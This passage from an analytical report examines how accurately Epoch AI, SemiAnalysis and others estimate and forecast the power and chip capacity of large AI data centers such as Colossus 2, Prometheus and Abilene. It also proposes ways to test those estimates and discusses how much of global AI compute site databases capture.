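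Cleanview also found, from its own analysis of satellite images, that Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1,000 MW in March 2026, which it said was five times Stargate's capacity at the time. That comparison probably mixes two measures of power, because Stargate's 200 MW was IT power. If both sites are measured in IT power, New Carlisle was about 4.4 times as large.

The Fayetteville forecast was wrong mostly about size. Epoch AI called the site "borderline" in November and now lists it at 636 MW of IT power when finished. At that size, it would need a peak PUE of 1.57 to reach 1,000 MW of facility power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them. The existing buildings were also late. One still seemed to be in final testing in May, two months after the forecast date for the whole site.

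Part of the error at Prometheus comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. In April 2026, an industry expert told its researchers that five buildings didn't hold the AI chips they had assumed, and that the first tent wasn't for AI either. Excluding these buildings cut the site's final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, a reduction of roughly 180 MW of IT power. If they still counted, Prometheus would pass 1,000 MW of facility power around the end of November 2026, still about six months later than forecast.

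These are large errors for forecasts made only two to nine months in advance. New Carlisle was forecast to pass 1,000 MW within three months and took more than four. Colossus 2 still passed that level less than 16 months after land clearing began, though its owner had projected 12. An analyst who predicted only that both sites would pass 1,000 MW in the first half of 2026 would have been right.

Later forecasts were less one-sided. Epoch AI's data from around June 2026 projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e on July 1, a date that has since been brought forward by two weeks. Buildings 5 and 6 at Abilene were ready at least seven weeks before the November date in the same data. But the biggest changes were still delays. Prometheus was due to reach about 1.0 million H100e in October 2026, and that date has moved to July 2027.

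Even past dates can be revised. The June data listed Prometheus at 760,000 H100e on May 28, enough to make it the largest AI data center then known. The current entry lists only 419,000 H100e on that date, so a historical chart made from the June data would show a record that Prometheus probably never held.

### A larger test

Five sites are too few to show how late data centers usually are. SynMax, which sells forecasts based on weekly satellite images, published a larger comparison in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* The comparison starts with a September 2025 list of 168 projects, totaling 11,000 MW, that were due online by the end of June 2026. Only 5,500 MW of that arrived on time.

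However, SynMax found that about 10,000 MW of data centers came online in the period, roughly half from projects that weren't on the September list. The list's total was almost right only because the projects it missed happened to offset the late ones, so it could have given a good estimate of national capacity despite being badly wrong about the sites.

SynMax's claims about its own forecasts need more caution. The company estimated the earliest date builders could finish each project and compared it with the reported start date. Twelve projects had reported dates earlier than SynMax's estimate, and all but one, a 30 MW site, missed them. This is good evidence that satellite images can be used to identify impossible schedules, although 12 projects is a small sample. SynMax also reports 79% accuracy, by capacity, in identifying delays among projects with somewhat more realistic dates. Half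 of the listed capacity was late, so a forecaster who called every project late would have scored about 50% on the whole list.

### Why the dates slip

Meta's Prometheus site is the clearest case of a delay caused by power. Its northern tents looked complete in August 2026, but a drone flight showed no turbines operating at the gas plant next to them. Based on documents about the plants, Epoch AI expected two southern tents and the first six northern ones to start operating in November 2026. The last six northern tents depend on another plant that isn't due until the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand finished for almost two years before Meta can use them.

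At Abilene, chip supply seems a more likely cause of the delay to Buildings 3 and 4. By January 2026, the smaller substation and the gas turbines had a combined capacity of about 560 MW, slightly less than the 588 MW of facility power that four buildings could draw. The two buildings also looked complete in March, but Oracle delivered most of the next 200,000 chips between June and August. Oracle hasn't given this explanation, and internal work that satellites can't see may also have delayed the buildings.

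Company statements did little to reveal the delay. In September 2025, Oracle expected all seven remaining buildings to be complete in mid-2026. In March 2026, it said Abilene "remains on schedule", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). By September 2026, it had delivered only five of the seven. Oracle may have meant only that the buildings themselves would be complete, since all eight had roofs by late July. It also had a strong reason to avoid describing anything as a delay, because shareholders were suing it over its disclosures about the project.

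Capacity can become unavailable after it starts up. Tom's Hardware reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days. A database that records only start dates would not show the outage.

Financing and new chips can change a plan before construction begins. Oracle and OpenAI considered expanding Abilene by another 600 MW, but financing talks were slow, and power for the expansion was about a year away. Nvidia's Rubin chips would be available by then, so OpenAI risked filling the new buildings with older chips. It decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft later agreed to take an adjacent 900 MW site from Crusoe, according to Epoch AI. These changes would have made an estimate of OpenAI's share wrong while leaving an estimate of the total computing planned around Abilene fairly accurate.

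On-site power plants also make projects more expensive, which can delay them if the developer has to borrow more. Cleanview quotes Crusoe's chief executive as saying its data centers cost $19.2 billion per 1,000 MW including the gas plants, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips.

Opposition and permit problems mainly threaten sites at an earlier stage. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for Stargate's Project Jupiter in March 2026, and environmental groups have asked federal regulators for more time for public comment. Cleanview thinks that could delay the project by years. In Ohio, Lordstown has banned future data centers, though Stargate's site there was already under way. These obstacles don't explain the errors in the five forecasts, which were all for campuses with buildings already standing. They matter more for forecasts like the late 2028 date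 Epoch AI gave in April for five Stargate sites that had no operating buildings.

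## How accurate are the estimates, and how could that be checked?

Once a forecast opening date passes, anyone can see whether the building opened on time. Capacity estimates are harder to check because the owner usually keeps the true figure private. The evidence on accuracy so far consists of a few error figures from Epoch AI, some public corrections, and one large site that its owner had to describe to investors.

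### Epoch AI's error figures

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model in several ways:

| What Epoch AI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooling capacity in two cases with ground truth | "Near-perfect" estimates |
| Cases with another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count | The model gave 77–118% of the reference value |
| IT power estimates in general | Within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value 80% of the time |
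| Manufacturers' specifications | Real cooling capacity could be up to twice the model's figure, or as little as half |

Ground truth here means a reliable figure that Epoch AI obtained independently of its estimate. The factor of 1.4 is the most useful result for readers of the database. If Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power at 100 MW, there should be an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. About one in five estimates, or roughly 19 of the 96 sites, should miss by more than that, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The factor applies only to IT power, and an estimate of computing capacity can also be wrong about the chips.

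Epoch AI reports it hasn't seen errors as large as a factor of two. If its errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the 80% figure implies that fewer than one estimate in 100 would be that far off. However, at Google's Omaha site, the default formulas would have given more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI lists.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. There are only two cases, and a method that came within a factor of 1.4 half the time would have a one in four chance of doing so in both. Both cases also tested cooling capacity, which is only the first half of the calculation.

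The range of 77–118% has a different problem. Epoch AI notes that the model's largest error was initially higher, and that it then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A model tuned on a set of sites will usually fit those sites better than new ones, so a fair error figure has to come from sites that Epoch AI didn't use for tuning.

The reference values are also partly estimates. To calculate IT power from a chip count, an analyst multiplies by the rated power of a server and an assumed overhead of 1.14. In the training experiment described earlier, a server never drew more than 82% of its rated power. If an owner had sized the cooling for that peak, a cooling model that gave 82% of the reference value might be right, and the reference value would be too high. Comparing the two calculations also wouldn't reveal an error that they share.

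The factor of 1.4 is wider than the 77–118% range, so Epoch AI seems to have allowed for some of these problems. It is a reasonable working figure for a building with visible cooling of a known type, but it has not yet been tested.

### Colossus 2 before the filing

The best natural test of the estimates' accuracy is Colossus 2 in Memphis, because outsiders published estimates of its capacity months before the owner described the site in a securities filing.

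Elon Musk's xAI bought a warehouse for its Colossus 2 data center on March 7, 2025. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site by August 22 and estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt (1,000 MW) training cluster and would reach 1,500 MW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Epoch AI publicly disagreed on January 19. It had found only 350 MW of cooling capacity at the site, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware story. This was too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter, when cold air makes the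 coolers more effective. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1,000 MW by May.

Musk's figure is for power, so it can't be compared directly with the 350 MW of cooling. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4, that much cooling would support 250 to 350 MW of IT power, or 350 to 490 MW for the whole facility. Even if Musk meant facility power, his figure was at least twice what the cooling could support.

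### What the filing disclosed

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on June 1 before selling shares to the public, lists the chips and "compute power" of each phase. The last two columns here convert those figures using Epoch AI's usual ratios:

| Phase of Colossus 2 | Chips | "Compute power" | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
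| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 251 MW | 351 MW |
| Next phase, not yet fully operational | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Over 456 MW | Over 638 MW |

The filing contradicts Musk's January claim. The two clusters that SpaceX described as online total 430 MW of compute power, or about 686 MW of facility power. Colossus 2 was therefore still below 1,000 MW by both measures more than four months after the announcement.

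SpaceX still called its cluster "gigawatt-scale" in the filing. The filing's glossary applies that term to infrastructure "designed to" generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt, so the term can apply before a site uses that much power.

SemiAnalysis estimated that the first cluster had about 110,000 chips, which matches the filing that came out more than eight months later, but the match was partly luck. A site with 200 MW of cooling can support at most 200 MW of IT power, 16% less than the 239 MW in the table. SemiAnalysis got the right number of chips because it allowed about 1.8 kilowatts for each one. At Epoch AI's 2.09 kilowatts, the same cooling would have supported only 96,000. SemiAnalysis may also have had some idea of how many chips to expect, since it wrote that xAI had its chip allocations from Nvidia.

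The filing doesn't show how accurate Epoch AI's January estimate was, because it gives no date for the second cluster. If only the first cluster was running on January 19, the site needed 239 MW of IT power, and the cooling could have supported that with capacity to spare for the next chips. If the second was also running, the site needed 490 MW, and Epoch AI's estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

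SpaceX discloses that it brought the first cluster online in 91 days and the second in 64, but not when each count began. Epoch AI dates the first cluster to about October 19, 2025. Counting back 91 days gives July 20, which fits a July post by Musk showing racks at the site. The 91 days therefore probably began when the chips started to arrive, not when xAI bought the building in March. If the company began the second cluster as soon as it finished the first, the 64 days would end on December 22, before Epoch AI's post.

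Epoch AI's satellite images support a later date. On January 13, the large array of fans that would cool many of the new chips was "almost complete", and by April 6 it was operating. This is fairly good evidence that the second cluster wasn't at full power in January, but it relies on Epoch AI's own reading of the images. A dated chip count from SpaceX would be a much better test.

### Why the current entry can't be used as a test

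Epoch AI's current timeline for Colossus 2 closely matches the filing, but this is not evidence that its estimates are accurate, because Epoch AI revised the timeline after reading the filing. The timeline gives 239 MW of IT power for October 2025, 490 MW for April 2026 and 946 MW for June 2026. Each figure is 1.14 times the corresponding running total in the filing (210, 430 and 830 MW).

Epoch AI checked the last figure against the site's cooling and turbines. It calculated that in June the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, which are 90% and 95% of the 946 MW that the chips would need. Thomas's count for Cleanview, about 1,300 MW of temporary turbines in mid-May, gives a similar result of roughly 930 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4.

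The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI already knew what answer to expect. Epoch AI concluded from these calculations that SpaceX had completed the expansion on time, but cooling and turbines can be in place before the chips, so the calculations show only that the site was nearly ready for the expansion.

### What SpaceX reported later

SpaceX later published figures that provide another check. It reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is the number of chips installed in its data centers multiplied by the "all-in power draw" of each. This measure leaves out cooling and losses in power distribution, so it should be close to server power or IT power. SpaceX reported 1,000 MW at the end of March 2026 and attributed it to the two Colossus sites. According to Fortune (2026), the figure was 1,400 MW at the end of June, up from 400 MW a year earlier. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts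 of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1,700 MW for the end of September.

To compare these totals with Epoch AI's estimates, an analyst has to add Colossus 1. Epoch AI puts that site at 340 MW of IT power, or 298 MW of server power. This is roughly consistent with Anthropic, which rents the whole site, saying that the site has more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs.

| Date | SpaceX's figure | Epoch AI, server power at both sites | Difference |
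|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 1,000 MW | 728 MW (from its April 6 entry) | 272 MW |
| End of June 2026 | 1,400 MW | 1,128 MW | 272 MW |
| End of September 2026 | 1,700 MW | about 1,390 MW (from a later entry) | about 310 MW |

SpaceX's figure rose by 400 MW between March and June, which is consistent with the phase of "over 400" MW arriving in those three months. This is the best evidence that Epoch AI's mid-June date for that phase was about right. SpaceX rounds its totals to the nearest 100 MW, so the true increase could have been anything from 300 to 500 MW.

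The constant gap is harder to explain. SpaceX may define "all-in power draw" more broadly than "compute power". If it equals IT power, the gap shrinks to 170 MW in March and 114 MW in June. The company also counts every installed chip, and some may not have been running yet. But chips waiting at Colossus 2 can't easily explain the whole gap, because SpaceX reported 400 MW for June 2025, before the first racks seem to have reached that site. Colossus 1 alone doesn't account for that much, so the company may have had chips elsewhere.

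Adding up the clusters in the filing can still undercount the GPUs. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gets about 540,000 this way, but includes only the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. Including the rest of that site brings the total to at least 660,000.

The table mostly compares SpaceX's figures with each other, because Epoch AI took its numbers for Colossus 2 from the filing. This makes it a weak test of the cooling model's accuracy. All of the figures come from SpaceX, which states that its measure isn't actual power consumption. Nobody has published meter readings for either site.

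Even with better dates, Colossus 2 would be only one case. Its cooling equipment stands outside, its owner posts about it constantly, and several groups were photographing it, so a method that works well there could still do badly at one of Amazon's plain buildings.

### Public corrections

Corrections can reveal errors that a cooling model would not detect. For example, Epoch AI had mistakenly identified five older data centers at Meta's Prometheus complex as the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100 chips. The expert's correction described earlier ruled out those data centers and a tent, which cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

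The estimate for the whole site fell by only 17%, well within a factor of 1.4. But Epoch AI now counts no AI computing in the five buildings and the tent. More accurate fan counts wouldn't have prevented this mistake, which was about what the computers were for. The 129,000 H100s are presumably in other buildings, so an estimate of Meta's total computing could have been right even though the estimate for Prometheus was wrong.

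Epoch AI found this mistake only because somebody with inside knowledge spoke up. Insiders are more likely to notice an error about a famous site, and many have signed agreements that stop them from correcting it. The number of known corrections is therefore only a minimum for the number of errors, and the corrected errors may not be typical in size. A tracker with no public corrections isn't necessarily more accurate than Epoch AI, since it may not publish its corrections.

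Epoch AI's change log, which has more than 400 entries, separates "revisions", where Epoch AI changed its mind, from "buildout progress", where a site grew. In principle, a researcher could use the revisions to measure how far off the old estimates were. Some revisions are large, such as one that cut the estimated computing power of Huawei's Wuhu site by almost half.

The labels aren't reliable enough for that, though. On November 1, the log recorded "buildout progress" at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, only because an estimated opening date for two buildings had arrived. Four days earlier, it had recorded the addition of two other buildings as a "revision", although Oracle had announced their delivery in September. Anyone using the log to score the estimates would have to check the evidence for each change. A site may also have no revisions because nobody has examined it again.

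### When trackers agree or disagree

Another way to check an estimate is to compare it with a second tracker's. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares rankings of the largest AI campuses by SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's timeline, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana was the first to reach 1,000 MW, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI were ranking different things, so their disagreement is less serious than it looks. SemiAnalysis combined separate campuses if fast networks made it possible to train a model across them. Its top two entries were groups of Google sites, one around Omaha and one around Columbus, Ohio. It also counted ordinary cloud computing, so its total for the Columbus sites was more than 1,000 MW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI. Epoch AI tracks each campus separately and tries to count only the AI chips, so a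 group like that wouldn't appear on its list.

The units may differ too. Data Center Richness describes Epoch AI's 1,000 MW threshold as IT power, but when Epoch AI introduced the database, it used facility power. New Carlisle could therefore rank first on one list and fourth on the other even if both groups had the same megawatts for every building. A useful comparison would need both groups' figures for the same building, on the same date and in the same unit. Outsiders can rarely make that comparison without a SemiAnalysis subscription.

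SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 in August 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September 8. Both put the cooling capacity at about 200 MW. The two teams seem to have counted separately, so the number of chillers is probably right.

The two teams' agreement on 200 MW is less informative because both assumed that each chiller removes about 1.7 MW of heat, perhaps based on the same manufacturers' specifications. If the true figure were 1.2 MW, the site would have had only about 143 MW of cooling, and both estimates would have been wrong by the same amount.

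Trackers share assumptions as well as sources. Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 rests partly on a SemiAnalysis article that used 1.35 for a typical rented data center. If the two groups convert the same IT power to facility power, they will get similar results, but their agreement won't be independent evidence that the ratio is right. An outdated permit would also affect both estimates if both groups had read it.

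The circularity described earlier can also mislead readers who download both Epoch AI's chip ownership data and its site estimates. For Musk's company, the two would match even if the original analysis were wrong.

Disagreement between trackers is often more useful than agreement. If two estimates for the same building differ by a factor of two, at least one must be off by a factor of 1.4 or more, and the documents may show which.

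### How to run a proper test

A proper test would begin by drawing sites at random from a list. Most sites with known figures today are ones where a useful document turned up or whose owner shares information freely, and these are also the easiest to estimate. The sample should include sites with air-cooled chillers, with cooling towers and with no visible cooling, and should cover different sizes and countries. It would have to exclude sites that Epoch AI used to tune its model.

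For each site, the estimators would record its IT power, facility power, chip type and computing capacity on a particular date, with an 80% interval for each number. An independent group would store these estimates before anyone saw the true figures. A commercial firm that didn't want to share its data immediately could publish a cryptographic hash of its file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and release the file a year later.

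At least two teams should estimate each site without seeing each other's work or the existing databases. Giving one team only images and another only documents would show how much each kind of evidence contributes. If both teams had all the evidence, the differences between their estimates would show how much depends on judgment. Little-known sites would be better for this test, because teams can't be fully blind at a place like Colossus 2, where the owner's claims are widely known.

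The next step is to check whether about 80% of the 80% intervals contain the true figure, as they should if they are well calibrated. Thirty sites would be enough for a rough test. A well-calibrated team's intervals would contain the true figure at about 24 sites, with a less than 3% chance of 19 or fewer. If a team's intervals contained the true figure only 60% of the time, the chance of 19 or fewer would be about 70%, so the test would probably detect the overconfidence. With 10 sites, it would be hard to tell an overconfident team from an unlucky one.

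Calibration alone would reward vagueness, because an estimate of "10 to 2,000 MW" is almost always right. A common scoring rule for 80% intervals therefore adds a penalty for width:

Score = width of the interval + 10 × distance from the interval to the true value

Each range's score is its width plus ten times its distance from the true value, which is zero if the true value is inside the range. Lower scores are better. Suppose one team gives 71–140 MW for a site and another gives 30–300 MW. If the true value is 120 MW, they score 69 and 270. If it is 160 MW, the first team misses by 20 MW and scores 269, just better than the second team's 270. If sites differ greatly in size, the scorers should apply the rule to the logarithms of the figures, because otherwise a few giant campuses would determine the result.

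The test should also compare the estimates with a very simple method, such as using the developer's announced capacity or multiplying the floor area by a typical capacity per square meter. For Khazna's data center in Ajman, the industry's average construction time would have given a more accurate opening date than the developer's schedule. If counting fans is no more accurate than a method that takes five minutes, it isn't worth the cost of the images.

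Metered electricity would be the most reliable reference, but it measures use rather than capacity. If a facility's estimated capacity is 100 MW and its highest reading in a year is 85 MW, the estimate could still be right, because the site may never have run at full power. A reading of 120 MW would show that the estimate was too low. To detect estimates that are too high, testers would also need to know how full the building was, preferably from a count of the installed chips. At a site like Colossus 2, they would have to meter the turbines as well as the grid connection.

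### Who has the data

Some of the data needed for a test is already public. SpaceX's filings provide a series of company totals, which Charting the Rubicon's *SpaceX S-1 Chart Pack* traces back to the end of 2023, when the total was almost zero. Epoch AI's change log and SemiAnalysis's free articles contain dated estimates. Together, these are enough to score estimates for one or two companies, but most large owners don't publish comparable totals. Company totals also can't show whether the errors at individual sites cancel out.

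Utilities and grid operators have the meter readings. ERCOT, for example, must already have a figure for the highest demand at each large site in Texas, since it publishes the sum. It could compare these peaks with a researcher's estimates and publish only the overall result. This would test the estimates of facility power for sites on the grid, but not the estimates of the number or type of chips.

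The European Commission could run the same kind of test with its confidential figures for IT power, without releasing them. Researchers would submit their estimates once, and the Commission would return a single score for all the sites together. If it scored each site separately or allowed repeated submissions, researchers could work out the confidential figures. Ordinary cloud data centers would be useful in this test too, because the cooling model estimates heat removal whatever the computers are used for.

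The US Energy Information Administration could do something similar if its proposed survey goes ahead. A company's auditors could also confirm its figures under a confidentiality agreement.

Data center owners and their customers are the best sources for chip counts. Anthropic presumably knows what it rents at Colossus 1, and Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026, according to Bavto (2026). Contracts may prevent these customers from publishing details, but the owners could release figures for data centers they have closed or refitted, which should reveal little to competitors. Trackers could also publish their old estimates. SemiAnalysis's workbook from two years ago, for example, has probably lost most of its commercial value, and publishing it would show how accurate the firm's forecasts were.

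Another public test will come when SpaceX reports on the last quarter of 2026. Musk said that the company would finish the year with more than 2,000 MW, and the report should show whether it did. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) later reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, on November 3, that SpaceX had 3,600 MW under construction and now planned to add about 13,000 MW in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified more than 9,000 MW of it.

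SemiAnalysis would have to specify now what it means by capacity for its 2027 forecast to be scored fairly. SpaceX reports the power of installed chips, while SemiAnalysis forecasts data center capacity and noted in its 2025 article that chips start operating later than the buildings. If 13,000 MW of buildings were ready at the end of 2027 but only half of the chips had arrived, people could disagree about whether the forecast was right.

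## How much of the world's AI compute do site counts capture?

Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centers includes slightly less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. To calculate this share, called the database's coverage, an analyst needs a world total that doesn't come from the same list of sites. The best available total comes from chip sales.

### Counting sites and counting chips

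The total estimated capacity of all known sites leaves out any sites that nobody has found. Counting all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold avoids this problem, because it doesn't require knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies design AI chips, and most of them publish accounts.

Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips by splitting the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, based on its comments to investors, and dividing each model's share by an estimated price per chip. It estimates the number of Google chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and the number of Huawei chips by combining other analysts' estimates.

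The estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price, which is uncertain. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That implies about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a combined count 2% below Huang's. The gap in computing capacity is about 7%, because the model undercounted Blackwell chips and each one counts as 2.5 H100e.

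Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. Few analysts cover Trainium, and Epoch AI bases part of its Trainium estimate on its own analysis of Amazon's sites, so overestimating one site could raise both the site total and the chip total.

The chip count also leaves out some chip designers, which makes coverage look slightly higher than it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covered five designers and found a total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI has since added a sixth, the Chinese company Cambricon, but chips from any other designers are still missing.

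### From 26% to 46%

The sites on Epoch AI's list had 5.2 million operational H100e on March 31, 2026. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI usually assumes a three-month lag between sale and use, so all of these should have been running by the end of March. The listed sites therefore cover 26% of the total.

Epoch AI estimates coverage at 46% for December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rise came before mid-September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%. The list had grown from 56 sites in June to 86 by mid-September, and Epoch AI counted 99 in late November.

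Coverage can rise because Epoch AI adds sites to its list or because the sites already on it grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI's June data allow a rough split:

| H100e | End of March | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the June list | 5.2 million | about 12 million |
| Sites added since June | none | about 5 million |
| World total | 20.2 million | about 37 million |
| Coverage | 26% | 46% |

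The 37 million comes from assuming that the world total doubled every nine months, the rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for new capacity. The 12 million is the sum of Epoch AI's June projections, corrected for the largest known changes, such as the delay at QTS's Cedar Rapids campus. The 5 million is the difference between that 12 million and the 17 million H100e that 46% coverage implies.

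Without the added sites, coverage would have been about 32%. On these figures, new entries account for 14 of the 20 percentage points and growth at older entries for the other 6. But 17 million H100e may be too high. The list has 15,700 MW of IT power, so it would need to average 110,000 H100e per 100 MW. The five largest sites average that much, but many smaller sites have older or weaker chips. If the true figure is 15 million, the new entries account for only 9 points.

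So additions to the list probably account for 45% to 70% of the rise. Some of the added sites may have opened after March, and Epoch AI couldn't have counted those as operational any earlier.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten put coverage at only 15%. They seem to have combined an older coverage figure with the newer total of 20.2 million.

### Why the interval is so wide

Random errors at individual sites can't explain much of the interval. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a typical site's computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80% of the time. If the errors at 99 sites were independent, they would largely cancel out, and the estimated total would probably be within about 10% of the truth.

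Errors common to many sites don't cancel out when the sites are added together. For example, Google uses 17 of the 56 sites on the June list, so an error in the overhead figure that Epoch AI takes from Nvidia's servers would shift most of the estimates for those sites in the same direction.

The coverage estimate also depends on the assumed delay between sale and use, because sales are growing fast. A delay of six months instead of three would exclude the chips sold in late 2025 from the March calculation and raise coverage to about 32%. With no delay, coverage would be 20%.

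Errors in chip sales alone are unlikely to bring coverage to 79%, the top of the interval. If the listed sites do have 17 million H100e, that coverage would put the world total at only 22 million in early September, barely more than at the end of 2025. But Broadcom alone shipped about 3 million H100e of Google's chips in the second and third quarters of 2026. Coverage could be that high only if the listed sites have much more compute than Epoch AI estimates, or if the 2025 sales total was also much too high.

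### Where the rest is

Some of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The chip count goes back to 2022. About 19% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between February 2022 and October 2025 came before February 2024. Many of the chips sold in those first two years must have gone into buildings too old for the list, so even a search that found every eligible site wouldn't account for all the chips.

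Small sites probably account for much of the compute that site counts miss. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. They get less press coverage, and checking one takes nearly as much work as checking a site ten times its size.

Analysts may know where one of Amazon's standard cloud buildings is, but not realize that it contains AI chips. These buildings have no visible cooling fans.

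Rented halls are hard to count because the permit usually names the landlord, and several tenants may share a building. Epoch AI named neither the owner nor the user of the chips for six of the 56 sites on the June list, and all six belong to landlords such as STACK and Vantage. Shell companies also make it hard to tell who is behind a site.

Outside the United States, permits may not be online. Epoch AI sets a lower minimum size for foreign sites to make the list more balanced, but it has fewer documents to find them with.

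Analysts know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to specific companies. They call these "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100e. At least 10 million H100e therefore had a known owner but no known location in March.

Nobody has traced individual chips to their buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

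### Good on the largest sites, poor on the total

The missing 54% is about 20 million H100e. If it were all in sites as large as Colossus 2, there would be 14 more of them, each drawing over 1,000 MW, and journalists, neighbors and satellite analysts are very unlikely to have missed them all. The same compute would fit in about 360 sites of 50 MW, which is easy to believe. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide.

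The list can therefore include nearly all of the largest sites while missing half of the total compute. Epoch AI thinks few sites are larger than the ones it has found, though it expects to have missed at least one that was once the largest, perhaps abroad.

The list is useful for studying how much computing a company can put in one place, how fast the record for a single site is growing, and who holds it. Chip sales are the better source for estimating the world's total computing capacity or one country's share of it.

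The list is a particularly bad guide to overall growth. Its total roughly tripled between March and December, while the world total grew by perhaps 60–85%. The list's total grew faster because better searching found a larger share of the world's compute.

### China without permits

Coverage is harder to judge in China. Analysts rarely have a document like a Virginia air permit, so they use several weaker substitutes. State-owned buyers sometimes publish tenders that specify the servers they want, but these don't show whether the servers were ordered or delivered.

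Company statements can be even vaguer. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision Group has completed what the company calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility, in Inner Mongolia. A "unit" could mean one building, one hall or one network of chips.

Official totals can provide a rough check. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, says that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. Converting the total to H100e requires knowing the number format. The total equals about 183,000 H100e if it is for 8-bit numbers, or about 367,000 if it is for 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 is half as fast.

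Epoch AI's estimates for two sites in the region, Huawei's at Horinger and VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab, add up to 204,000 H100e. That is more than the official total for the whole region if the government counts 8-bit operations, so either it counts 16-bit operations, which seems more likely, or Epoch AI's figures are too high. If the government counts 16-bit operations and includes only AI chips, the two sites would hold just over half of the region's capacity.

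### What the Horinger study found

Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger, described earlier, shows how far satellite images can replace permits. Epoch AI dates the four AI buildings like this:

| Building | Estimated start | Main evidence | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 11, 2025 | Fans apparently turning | 42 MW |
| 4 | May 12, 2026 | Fans apparently turning, parked cars | 45 MW |
| 5 | August 18, 2026 | Fans apparently turning | 83 MW |
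| 2 | December 22, 2026 | Government notice, plus three months | 46 MW |

The first three dates are the days a satellite photographed signs of activity, so the buildings could have started earlier. Building 4 still had a crane over it on March 5 and could have started at any time in the next ten weeks. The notice for Building 2 is the record most similar to an American permit. The local government announced that the building had completed its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers.

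According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei's documents also indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which images can't show. Huawei designed these servers mainly for training and running large AI models.

Their main conclusion, that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, is much more certain than their estimate of 81,000 H100e for Horinger. Even 141,000 H100e, the top of their 90% confidence interval, would be just under 10% of Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2.

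The claim that Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI sites is less certain, because it depends on whether Cottier and Bye found the other large sites. They searched the major hubs and concluded that only Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's Wuhu site were likely to match or slightly exceed it. But Epoch AI's June data listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100e, more than any of the three has now. Epoch AI has presumably lowered that estimate since.

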